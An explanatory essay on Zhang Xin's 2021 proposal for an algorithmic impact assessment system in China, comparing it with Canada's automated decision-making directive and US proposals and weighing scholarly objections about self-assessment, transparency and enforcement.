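# Zhang Xin's proposal for an algorithmic impact assessment system in China

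## Why Zhang Xin wants algorithms assessed before they are used

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of the harm an algorithmic system may do. The organisation that builds or buys the system carries out the review before using the system, repeats it while the system runs, and takes on duties that depend on the result. By 2020 Canada had made such reviews compulsory for its federal agencies, and members of the US Congress had proposed them for companies. In 2021 the legal scholar Zhang Xin asked what a Chinese version should look like.

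Zhang works on the law of algorithms and artificial intelligence at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, and was an associate professor there when *AI revolution*, a China Daily feature (Yang and Liu, 2024), reported Zhang's views on governing generative AI. The article on impact assessment, 算法影响评估制度的构建机理与中国方案 (roughly, "How an algorithmic impact assessment system works, and a plan for China"), appeared in Studies in Law and Business (法商研究), 2021, no. 2, pp. 102–115. China had no general statute on personal information at the time; its legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) some months later, on 20 August 2021. This account of the article is based on its abstract, which outlines the argument, and uses Zhang's other work and the writings of other scholars to help fill in the steps.

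### The basic terms

Xu (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, a study of automated investment advice, adopts the definition of an algorithm as a series of instructions that tell a computer what to do. A credit-scoring algorithm, for example, takes in an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and produces a number. Lawyers call an algorithm a "black box" when outsiders cannot see how its inputs lead to its output.

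Automated decision-making is the use of software to evaluate people or to make or support decisions about them. It includes both a lender refusing everyone below a certain score and a loan officer reading the score before deciding.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. The organisation describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people's rights and sets out safeguards. It is related to algorithmic impact assessment but older, and Zhang wants the two to work together.

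### Algorithms as a social power

Zhang's argument starts from how widely algorithms are used, from online shopping and consumer credit to performance management at work, biometric identification and help with criminal sentencing. Zhang makes the argument in a Chinese law article that CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published in English. It holds that algorithms embedded this deeply in social and economic life become a new kind of "social power". The sociologist David Beer had already used the phrase in *The Social Power of Algorithms* (2017), which looked at what algorithms do and how organisations use those functions in the social world.

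Credit scoring is an example of this power. Applicants cannot negotiate their scores, seldom know which facts lowered them, and may be scored by the same vendor's model at the next lender. In practice, the score works like a rule for everyone who needs a loan, though no legislature debated it. The score also reflects value judgments. In *算法信任的法律性质*, a 2025 article on the legal nature of trust in algorithms, Huang argues that such judgments enter at every stage from data collection to output. For example, someone at the lender has to decide what counts as a default and how many good borrowers it is worth turning away to avoid one bad one.

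The phrase can mislead about who holds the power. In law, the lender chooses the model and sets the cut-off, and a duty to assess helps only if it falls on a person or company able to change the system. The power may also not be new. A bank manager with a paper file could refuse a loan for bad reasons too, and the article in the CSIS translation treats China's E-Commerce Law and consumer protection law as early responses to algorithmic discrimination, black boxes and collusion. If algorithms only do old wrongs faster, better enforcement of those laws might be enough. Zhang's case for a separate institution is more convincing where scale changes the harm, because a badly built model affects all of a lender's applicants rather than just those at a prejudiced manager's branch.

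### What a right to an explanation leaves open

Zhang had earlier approached the same problem largely from the individual's side in *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究* (2019), an article in the December issue of Peking University's law journal 中外法学. The article examined the right to an explanation, meaning a person's right to learn why an automated system decided as it did. Zhang argued that this right respects people's autonomy and gives them a basis for "technological due process", the procedural protection that a person should have when software takes part in a decision. Zhang also argued that it makes it harder for operators to shift the harms of their algorithms onto others, since a lender that must explain its refusals bears some of the consequences of the bad ones.

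Zhang thought the European model was inadequate and that the GDPR contained only a limited, weakened form of the right, with an incomplete structure, vague wording and a narrow scope. Article 22, for example, covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so lenders and scoring firms could argue that it didn't apply if a human was involved at any stage. (The EU's Court of Justice rejected part of that argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.) Zhang saw the data protection impact assessment as one way the weak right was reinforced in practice, because organisations have to act even if nobody has complained. Zhang's article on the right already listed "algorithmic impact assessment" as a keyword.

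The other article of 2019, 从算法危机到算法信任 ("From algorithmic crisis to algorithmic trust"), appeared in the journal of the East China University of Political Science and Law, no. 6, pp. 17–30. Huang cites it for two approaches to governing algorithms. One gives individuals data rights and relies on them to intervene in automated decisions (pp. 21–22). The other relies on specialist agencies and other outside supervisors (pp. 23–25), who can do some of what individuals cannot. Huang criticises the first approach as too demanding for individuals, because most users lack the skill to judge an algorithm, its structure is hard to follow, and those who do object meet obstacles in asserting their rights.

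Even a capable and persistent applicant would miss unequal treatment of groups. Suppose a lender's model scores 100,000 people, 20,000 of them in the countryside. It wrongly refuses 6 per cent of the rural applicants and 2 per cent of the others, or 1,200 and 1,600 people respectively. All 2,800 may ask for reasons and receive a true answer about their own file, such as a short repayment history or an irregular income. None of them learns that rural applicants face three times the error rate, because that figure appears only when someone compares the files. *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现*, an article on types of algorithmic fairness, distinguishes fairness to individuals from fairness to groups, and a right that people exercise one at a time serves fairness to individuals much better.

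A further weakness is that people can ask for reasons only after the decision, and only if they learn that software had a part in it. If an advertising system never shows someone a job vacancy, that person has no decision to contest. A successful complaint may correct one refusal but leave the model unchanged.

A lender that assesses the model before using it can run it on past applications, break down the errors by region and fix the fault before refusing anyone. This works only if the lender has suitable records and thinks to compare those groups. Past applications may also differ from future ones, which is a reason to repeat the assessment while the model is in use. The individual right is still needed, because if a sound model uses a file that contains another person's debt, the applicant is the one most likely to notice.

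### Transparency and trust

Zhang first expects assessment to make algorithms reasonably transparent and thereby build trust. Reasonable transparency is a modest standard. Xu argues that absolute transparency does not exist and that most algorithms will remain secret, but that people can still benefit from a short explanation of an algorithm's assumptions and limits, its logic and function, its designers, its risks and any major changes to it. A lender could include all of this in an assessment report without publishing the exact weights in its model, which competitors would copy and some applicants would exploit.

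The report has a use beyond informing the public. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes a framework in which the creator of a system assesses its potential social harms before implementation and documents the work, so that others can later use the record to hold the creator accountable and make policy. The framework's weak point, according to the article, is that it relies on expertise and information that only the creators have. A regulator reading the lender's report sees the tests that the lender chose to run. Zhang's argument that assessment leads to transparency therefore assumes either that companies report candidly or that outsiders can check them.

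It also assumes that the developers understand their own system. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, is fairly hopeful about this, citing rapid progress in explainable AI, the techniques for making a model's workings understandable. Some models are designed to be open to inspection, while others can be explained only after the fact. An Jincheng also explains more fully why transparency might lead to trust. Transparency helps developers improve a system and prove that it works, supports communication and reasoned exchange, and lets people monitor algorithmic power.

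Huang is more demanding about trust. A company can make people trust an algorithm by deceiving them or deleting unfavourable information, so the law has no reason to promote trust for its own sake. Huang accepts that users who cannot examine an algorithm may reasonably rely on outside evidence, such as expert access, public audits or a record of past performance, provided that evidence bears on whether the algorithm deserves trust. On this view, an assessment report justifies some trust in the lender if it discloses the error rates and someone has checked them, but very little if it only states that the model is fair.

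In *算法透明原则的迷思*, Shen objects that transparency, as a form of regulation in advance, is inherently weak and usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen would give it a supporting role and have regulators focus on holding operators accountable after the event. This objection applies to any scheme in which companies merely file a description of their algorithms. It has less force against an assessment that includes testing, because accountability after the event needs evidence. If a court asks two years later whether the lender knew about its rural error rate, a dated assessment will help answer that. Shen and Zhang disagree less about such a record than about whether it is worth requiring every operator to produce one in advance, when most systems may never cause a dispute.

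### Fitting the rules to the setting

Zhang next argues that assessment lets regulators fit their demands to the setting in which an algorithm operates. The same statistical technique can rank films or loan applicants, but a mistake is far more serious for an applicant, who may lose the chance to buy a home, than for someone choosing a film. A single rule for both would be too strict for the film service or too lenient for the lender. An assessment begins with questions such as who is affected, how seriously, and whether they can undo the result, and the answers determine the safeguards.

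In the 2019 article on explanation, Zhang proposed to measure explanations by an algorithm's field of application and its "social embeddedness", the degree to which it has become part of social life. The 2021 proposal applies a similar test to regulation more widely.

Assessing an algorithm before use works only if someone can name the setting in advance. This is easy for a credit score but not for a large language model, a difficulty Zhang has since taken up. In *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑戰與治理型監管*, an article prompted by ChatGPT and similar systems, Zhang contrasts the EU's approach to governing AI, which is based on risk, with China's, based on the type of actor, and that of the United States, based on application. Zhang finds that all three took shape around an earlier generation of AI and fit general-purpose models poorly. The developer of such a model cannot list every use that customers will find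 for it, whereas a lender that builds a scoring tool on it knows what the tool is for. Zhang's advice in the China Daily feature, to design governance around the AI industry's value chain, suggests that the two could divide the assessment. The developer would report on the model's general faults and the lender on its effects in lending.

### The link with data protection

Zhang also wants algorithmic impact assessment to connect with data protection impact assessment. The two overlap heavily when a lender scores people's credit. The GDPR expressly requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation uses automated means to evaluate people systematically and extensively, and bases significant decisions on the results. The lender would have to describe the same data and purpose in both assessments, so a shared file would save it from doing that work twice.

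A data protection review, however, starts with where the lender got personal data, whether the lender needs it, and who can read it. An algorithmic review starts with the decision and its effects, including effects on groups, and it also covers systems that use little or no personal data. For example, a model that sets loan terms by district from aggregate statistics might raise few data protection issues but still treat people in one district badly.

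The gap between a data review and an algorithmic assessment was wider in China than in Europe. *欧盟数据保护影响评估制度及其镜鉴*, which compares the EU and Chinese data reviews, finds that the Chinese personal information security impact assessment concentrates on what happens to people after a leak, while the European one concentrates on protecting their rights and interests. A lender with a secure database could pass the Chinese review and still refuse loans to creditworthy farmers, so Zhang has good reason to want an algorithmic assessment alongside the data review. If the two are combined in a single form, however, a company may answer the familiar questions about storage and consent carefully and the new ones only briefly.

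## The Canadian and US models behind the proposal

Zhang drew on a working Canadian model that includes a questionnaire, a score and duties based on the score. The US models were mainly proposals, including a bill in Congress aimed at companies and a research institute's framework for public agencies.

### Which decisions Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board is the Canadian cabinet committee that sets rules for how federal departments run themselves. Its rules on algorithms, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. The 2021 text applies to any system, tool or statistical model that recommends or makes an administrative decision about a client. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges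 or interests, such as refusing a benefit. Because the directive covers recommendations, a department cannot avoid the rules by having an official make the final decision. Zhang had criticised the GDPR's scope as too narrow to prevent this.

The 2021 text left out systems in test environments, national security systems and systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. It covered only services to people outside government. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening of employees.

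According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last revised in June 2025, the directive now applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses taxes and pays out child benefits, is a large exception because its own statute exempts it. At the institutions it applies to, the directive covers software that assists or replaces human judgment. This includes a tool that screens résumés or one that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding on eligibility, but not a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation requires it. Older systems come under the directive once a department changes them significantly, for example by using them on a different group of clients.

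### How the questionnaire produces a level

A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the risk questions, which cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. Departments have to state, for instance, whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain, how long the effects of a decision could last, and how much harm people could suffer if the system wrongly overlooked them. They also have to state whether they have compared the system's performance for clients of different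 gender, age, race, language or disability, a comparison that no single refused applicant can make.

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department with less than 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which means fewer than 62 of the 77, gets no credit for them in its final score. At 62 or more, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a share of the 169 possible points, gives the impact level:

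- Level I (little to no impact): 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II (moderate): 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III (high): 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV (very high): 76 to 100 per cent

Departments score themselves, and some of the instructions favor them. Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question can make a system look safer. A few questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients, have a separate "unsure" answer. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, collect the other 67 and still qualify for the deduction. Many of the answers at the design stage are statements of intent, and the second questionnaire, before launch, is supposed to show whether the department did what it had planned.

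### What each level requires

The level then fixes the safeguards. These were the main ones in 2021:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation on how the system works | Same as Level III |
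| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | Optional | Optional | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

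At every level, departments also had to test their data for bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule, tell clients how to challenge a decision and publish the final results of the questionnaire.

Peer review is less demanding than the name suggests. Levels II and III require only one expert, who may be a government employee or a contractor paid by the department, and a department may instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends, but does not require, involving people from affected groups where possible.

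The amendments of April 2023 kept the levels and tightened several duties. Departments now had to publish the questionnaire results before launch, along with the peer review or a plain summary of it. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also extended bias testing from the data to the model and added an analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors. Level I systems are exempt from that analysis. The directive changed again in 2025. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, published by a consultancy, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025.

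Level I matters most for checking whether departments score themselves honestly, because peer review begins at Level II and no outside expert has to examine the answers that put a system in Level I. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers software for managing the employment insurance workload. The software scored 30 points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify clients. That may well be the right grade, but the only remaining checks on it are the Secretariat, which oversees compliance, and any member of the public who reads the published form. There is no independent regulator, and the penalties for breaking the rules are those the Treasury Board can impose under the Financial Administration Act.

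### An invented example

A hypothetical federal department builds a model that reads disability benefit applications and recommends approval or refusal to an officer, who decides. The department's scores are also invented, but the maximum scores come from the current questionnaire.

| Risk area | Invented score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 7 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
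| Decision | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | 29 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 91 | 169 |

The department also earns 58 of the 77 mitigation points, or 75 per cent. This is too few for the deduction, so its score stays at 91, which is 54 per cent of 169 and puts the system at Level III. At that level, as the table above shows, an officer must make the final decision, the deputy head must approve the system, and the department must publish documentation on how it works.

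Before launch the department consults organisations of disabled people and gains four more mitigation points. It now has 62, or just over 80 per cent, and may deduct 15 per cent of 91, which is 13.65. The new score of 77.35 is 46 per cent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The department still needs one peer reviewer and still has to explain each refusal, but the deputy head's approval is no longer necessary and neither is a human decision. (If it then removed the officer, it would have to fill in a new questionnaire, and full automation might raise the score again.)

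Any risk score from 87 to 99 would fall from Level III to Level II in the same way. The deduction gives departments a good reason to consult people and improve their data. But the reward is crude, because someone the system wrongly refuses loses the same benefit at either level, and four points can decide whether the rules guarantee them a human decision.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

In April 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the US Congress. The bill would have required companies to conduct algorithmic impact assessments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would have had two years to write the detailed rules. These would have applied to businesses with more than $50 million in average annual receipts, businesses holding personal information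 on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers.

These companies would have to assess their "high-risk" automated decision systems, including those that evaluate people extensively and contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. An assessment would examine how a system's design and training data affect accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and weigh the system's benefits against its costs. New systems would need an assessment before use. The bill also called for a separate data protection impact assessment of high-risk information systems, so it already paired the two reviews as Zhang proposes.

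The bill would cover a large finance company that scores loan applicants but not a bank that does the same, because the FTC has no jurisdiction over banks.

Companies could decide whether to publish an assessment, so the public might never see the results. They would have to consult outside auditors and experts only where reasonably possible. They would also have to address the problems they found, and the FTC and state attorneys general could sue them if they did not comply. Much would still depend on the companies' own judgment, which is the main difficulty discussed in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*.

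The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The later versions focus on "critical decisions" in areas such as employment, housing, credit, education and health care. They would also require companies to send summary reports to the FTC, and the FTC to publish some of the information in a public repository. This would make it harder for a company to ignore an assessment after completing it. Congress has passed none of them, and the 2025 bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

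### The AI Now framework and federal practice

The AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* in 2018, a year before the first bill. In it, Dillon Reisman and colleagues proposed that public agencies assess the systems they already use and those they plan to buy. An agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system, a list of its systems and its own assessment of their effects on fairness and bias. It would do this before acquiring a new system, while it could still decide not to.

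This plan gives people outside the agency a much larger role than Canada's does. Researchers would get access to study a system over time, and the public could comment on the assessment and raise questions that the agency had missed. Governments would also create procedures for affected people to challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. Enforcement would depend largely on these challenges, which require time and expertise from affected communities. The plan has no scores or levels, so agencies would have less guidance on how much scrutiny a system needs. The framework was a think-tank proposal and was not binding.

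The White House Office of Management and Budget later issued binding instructions to US federal agencies, first in 2024 and then in a replacement memorandum, M-25-21, in April 2025. The replacement gave agencies a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing and a written impact assessment before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular system. These instructions are the closest American counterpart to Canada's directive, but they came several years after Zhang's article.

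### Zhang's reading of the two countries

Zhang finds that Canada and the United States direct algorithmic impact assessment mainly at public services. Canada's directive fits this description because it binds only government. A bill that would have set duties for Canadian companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Which American texts Zhang relied on must be inferred, but the description fits the AI Now framework and not the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill aimed at private companies that was not law in 2021.

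A cabinet can order its own departments to publish their assessments and can refuse to approve a system. Companies have trade secrets and competitors, and the 2019 US bill would have let them decide whether to publish. Canada's experience shows how to grade systems and attach duties to each grade, but it therefore gives little evidence of how private firms would behave under the same rules.

Zhang also describes the two countries as combining framework rules with collaborative governance, in which the state shares the work of setting and checking rules with companies, experts and the public. The description of framework rules fits both countries well. The directive sets general duties and leaves the detail to a questionnaire that officials can revise without going to Parliament, and the US bill left the detail to the FTC. The extent of collaboration varies more. The Secretariat consulted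 academics and civil society when it developed the questionnaire, and it lets others reuse it under an open licence. But each department that uses the questionnaire largely chooses whom to consult and who reviews its system. Only the AI Now framework gives the public a regular part in checking individual assessments.

Zhang bases assessment on the system's technical architecture, the dimensions of its impact, and accountability. The Canadian questionnaire covers all three, and its points roughly indicate their weight. The areas on the system, the algorithm and the data carry 87 of the 169 risk points, while those on the decision and its impact carry 60. Accountability is covered mostly by the mitigation questions, the duties at each level, and the rule that a named senior official answers for the system.

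Because of the weighting, a system with the maximum score for its decision and impact, and zero for everything else, would reach only 36 per cent, which is Level II. This is an extreme case, since real systems always score some points elsewhere. But a simple program with grave effects can still score lower than a complicated one with milder effects, even though the Secretariat defines the levels by how serious and lasting the effects are.

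Zhang finally observes that the assessment tools change with technology and are applied throughout a system's life. Canada has kept revising its tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the tool's managers call it a work in progress. In May 2024 it still had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions; it now has 65 and 41.

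Coverage of a system's whole life was less complete when Zhang wrote. The 2021 directive required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, but to update the assessment only when a system's functions or scope changed. A benefits model could therefore keep its original assessment for years even if the people applying for the benefit changed. The 2023 amendments first made regular reviews of the assessment compulsory. The US bill would have let the FTC decide how often companies reassessed systems already in use.

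## The system Zhang recommends for China and the objections to it

Zhang recommends that China settle on a plan and a basic path for building the assessment system, and that it write detailed rules and enforce them effectively. Zhang also recommends that people inside and outside an organisation assess its algorithms jointly, with incentives for the organisation to do so honestly. The abstract does not specify a lead regulator, a threshold for deciding which systems need an assessment, or a penalty for skipping one. Other scholars have since proposed ways to fill some of these gaps.

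### A plan and a path

A plan has to specify which systems need an assessment. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, when the people able to estimate them have little reason to do so, and when the public has no other way to find out. A lender's scoring model meets all three conditions, while a program that sorts parcels by postcode probably meets none.

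How China introduces the system matters because Zhang found that the North American models concentrated on public services, while companies hold much of the algorithmic power that worries Zhang. Selbst describes how the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, though meant for the public sector, also came to cover any project that needed federal money or a federal permit. Private developers have therefore carried out impact assessments for as long as governments have. In the same way, a Chinese regulator could ask for an algorithmic assessment when a lender applies for a licence. Zhang does not say in the abstract whether the system should grow this way, through a new statute, or by extending the existing data reviews.

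### Detailed rules and enforcement

Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, later wrote in *算法影响评估制度的实践路径分析* (2024) that assessments in practice lack detail, cover too broad a range of algorithms and use methods that are not transparent enough. They propose sorting algorithms by a preliminary estimate of risk, then examining four things: the input data and features, the target and results, the arrangements for human intervention, and the response when individuals exercise their rights. For a lender, these would include how it uses applicants' addresses, how it defines a default, whether an officer can overrule the score and how it handles requests for reasons.

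They would also concentrate on complex algorithms that use machine learning. This makes sense where complexity hides faults, but simple programs can also have grave effects. A crude scorecard, for example, can shut people out of credit as effectively as a neural network. Focusing on complexity risks underrating such programs, just as Canada's points system can give them a low impact level.

China has been slow to write such rules. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and required some providers to carry out security assessments. According to Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a technical document of February 2024 was the first to set out, at national level, what an assessment of AI algorithms should examine and by what standards. It covers training data, the model and safety measures. The document provides some of the detail that Zhang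 wanted, but not the enforcement. It is not binding, and Jia expects its effect to depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. Jia still values it as a start, because officials can refine standards only after trying them.

Enforcement varies widely among existing Chinese rules on other kinds of self-assessment. Another scholar, Zhang Li of China University of Political Science and Law, collects several of these rules in *自我评估工具的规制逻辑及其法治调适* (2025), a general study of self-assessment. The central bank requires banks and payment companies to assess their own protection of consumers and report the results. If they fail to submit the material, they face a warning, a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, or both. The fine applies to missing reports, not misleading ones. Under the Work Safety Law, a company that does not assess major hazards may have to stop production. A fine of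 up to 30,000 yuan would have little effect on a large lender, but an order to stop using a model would be serious.

### Assessment from inside and outside

Zhang's joint design combines internal and outside assessors. A lender's own staff, for example, have the records and can change the model, but they also have reasons to play down what they find. Outsiders have less reason to do so, but they also know less. If the staff test error rates for men and women, an outsider with access to the same data can repeat the test and then compare rural with urban applicants. The abstract does not say who the outsiders would be, when they would get involved, or what would happen if the two sides disagreed.

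Zhang Qingbo, another legal scholar, describes the role of outside assessors in more detail in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), though only for algorithms that government agencies use. Specialist third parties would regularly check whether the data are accurate, complete and up to date, and would test the system's logic, code and outputs. Agencies would publish the third parties' reports so that the public could also monitor the assessors. A government can order its own departments to accept this, but a company would object that publication exposes its trade secrets. A version for companies might therefore need a confidential report for the regulator and a shorter public one.

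Incentives are the hardest part of the system. A lender that records its high error rate for rural applicants creates evidence against itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that repairing the fault costs 2 million yuan and that the regulator fines lenders 5 million for hiding it. If lenders who report and repair a fault pay no fine, reporting costs them 2 million. The expected cost of hiding the fault is 7 million, the fine plus the repair, multiplied by the chance that an outsider finds it. Reporting is therefore cheaper if that chance exceeds about 29 per cent. If the regulator also fines lenders 1 million for faults they report themselves, the chance has to exceed about 43 per cent. The example leaves out lawsuits and reputation, but it shows why incentives cannot work without a real prospect of outside checks.

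As one such incentive, Zhang Li suggests that other state bodies should not use a company's self-assessment as evidence for decisions against it unless a law or regulation clearly provides otherwise. Companies would then have less to fear from being candid, but the self-assessment might be less useful to a court or another regulator trying to establish what the lender knew.

### Who controls the knowledge

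Selbst doubts that companies will assess themselves well, more because of the discretion they have than because of dishonesty. A lender, for example, must decide which harms count, which groups to compare and how large a difference matters. It can answer every question truthfully and still avoid the comparison that would embarrass it. Assessment has two aims: to make companies think about harm early and to create a lasting record. Selbst expects the first to be difficult to achieve in the short term because of the profit motive and the fear of liability.

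Zhang's best reply is that an outside assessor would give the lender less control over which tests are used. But Selbst expects professional assessors to depend financially on the companies they examine and to win business by being friendly to them. Some auditing firms already offer "collaborative" audits, and some companies use audits for publicity. The joint design therefore answers the objection only if someone other than the lender chooses and pays the assessor, or if publication makes a lenient assessor easy to spot. It is unclear from Zhang's abstract whether either condition would be met.

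Even an independent assessor arrives after the early design decisions have been made. If the lender's engineers considered a fairer model in the first month and dropped it without leaving a note, no later test will reveal that. Selbst still thinks assessment is worth having, because its record-keeping aim does not require full compliance. A regulator can learn from many lenders' incomplete files which design decisions tend to cause which problems, and the habit of documentation may gradually change how engineers work. Selbst advises regulators to ask for information at "pause points" in development and to build on the documentation standards that engineers are already adopting. A Chinese rule could require a short record when the lender chooses its training data, when it sets the cut-off score and before it launches the model. Zhang can easily accept this advice, but would have to promise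 less from the system in its early years.

### Before or after the harm

Shen Weiwei's *算法透明原则的迷思* (2019) predates Zhang's proposal and criticizes a narrower idea, algorithmic transparency. Shen uses the term to mean disclosing an algorithm's source code, input data and outputs, and gives good reasons why this often cannot work. Terrorists could study the algorithm that selects airline passengers for extra screening if it were disclosed. Google once published how it ranked websites, and content farms and fraudulent sites used the information to climb the results. Credit models contain trade secrets and personal data.

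Even where disclosure is possible, it may achieve little. Judges and the public cannot read code, a system that keeps learning soon differs from the version its owner disclosed, and a company can hide the important file among thousands of useless ones. Shen cites Heartbleed, a security flaw in open-source software that went unnoticed for two years although the code was public.

Much of this does not apply to an impact assessment, which need not disclose the model itself. An Jincheng proposes a layered system of flexible, neutral and strict transparency rules instead of a single demand for openness, which would allow this kind of partial disclosure. Shen also approves of a 2017 list of principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, the American computing society. One is that institutions should test their models, record the methods and results, and check regularly for discriminatory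 effects. Shen counts this as regulation after the event, but a lender can do the first round of testing before it refuses anyone a loan, so Shen's preferred policy overlaps with Zhang's on this point.

The remaining disagreement is about cost. Shen argues that prevention makes sense when it costs less than the harm, but that with machine learning it is expensive and uncertain, while conduct and consequences are usually clearer afterwards. Zhang can answer that regulators could limit the expense by grading systems by impact and requiring a full assessment only of those with serious impacts.

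Relying on liability also poses a problem. Shen's main success story is file-sharing software, which American courts dealt with through copyright claims. The film and music companies that brought those claims knew they had suffered a loss and could afford to sue. But farmers who are refused cannot see the error rate for their group, and each one's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

Some of Shen's objections still hold. Software can fail under conditions that nobody tested, and repeated assessment will catch only some of these failures. A sound assessment also does not prove that the operator followed the assessed rules in a given case. Shen gives the example of Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program called COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend. However open the program was, Loomis could still doubt that it had produced his rating. Joint assessment would remove this doubt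 only if the outsiders also sampled individual decisions, which Zhang's abstract does not mention.

### Legal limits and remedies

Zhang Li is concerned about the power of the agency that orders an assessment. In many fields the agency drives self-assessment, even though it looks like a company regulating itself. The agency makes the company supply the first proof of the facts and passes part of its own responsibility on to the company. Zhang Li therefore wants a firmer legal basis as the pressure on companies increases, and sorts the cases by whether the company may decline to assess itself and whether the agency judges the report's content.

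| | Agency judges the content | Agency checks only that the file is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Company must assess itself | A law or regulation must authorise the duty | The duty must not conflict with higher-ranking law |
| Company may choose | The agency needs a reasonable justification | The agency can act without specific authorisation |

Zhang Xin's system would most likely fall in the top left cell because it includes effective enforcement and outside scrutiny. A ministry could not then create it through a guidance document. According to Zhang Li, lower-ranking rules also could not extend the duty to more companies, add criteria, or turn a self-assessment into a mandatory third-party assessment. Under the joint design, the law that creates the duty would therefore also have to provide for the outside assessors.

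Zhang Li does support outside assessment where major public interests or irreversible risks are at stake, because a company has a conflict of interest in judging them. The company would remain responsible for the result. Whether credit scoring qualifies is debatable. A single refusal is usually reversible, but a faulty model covering millions of borrowers could well affect a major public interest.

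More assessors will not make up for the lack of remedies. Chinese courts generally review only final decisions, and a regulator's opinion of a self-assessment is usually just a step towards one. If a regulator rejects the lender's report and stops processing its application, the lender may have nothing to challenge. Zhang Li would allow a challenge as soon as the regulator's opinion halts the procedure, and would let companies contest findings with new evidence. These remedies protect the company, but a refused borrower would still have to rely on individual rights, such as the right to an explanation that Zhang Xin defended in 2019.

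Zhang Li also warns that an agency may treat a completed self-assessment as a reason to do nothing. After the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters, critics said US regulators had let Boeing certify its own work and reviewed it only superficially. Outside assessors could make this problem worse, because a passive regulator could rely on their approval as well as the company's. The effective enforcement Zhang calls for would address this if the regulator tests some systems itself.

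### Zhang's later work

Zhang's 2023 article on generative AI, *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑戰與治理型監管*, describes problems that make the original proposal harder to apply. Zhang argues that large language models challenge transparency, fairness and accountability because of their scale and because they extend easily to new tasks. For example, if a lender builds a loan adviser on another company's model, the lender may be unable to explain the model's answers, and each company can blame the other for a bad answer.

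The article calls for "governance-based regulation", in which regulators share authority more openly, combine different methods and keep their requirements compatible. Joint assessment fits this approach well because it is one way to open up the regulator's work. Compatibility would matter to a lender that might otherwise face different assessments from its financial regulator and the internet regulator. But sharing authority also makes it less obvious who should lead, which was already unspecified in the 2021 abstract.

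Zhang's 2024 article on fairness, *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现*, gives more detail on what an assessor should look for. It distinguishes fairness at the starting point, in the process and in the outcome. For example, a lender might have too few rural borrowers in its training data, use a feature that stands in for rural residence, or wrongly refuse rural applicants more often than urban ones. Zhang proposes a consistent framework for reviewing discrimination and a list of protected characteristics that varies with the setting and changes over time. Such a list would reduce the discretion that worries Selbst, because lenders could no longer choose every group comparison themselves.

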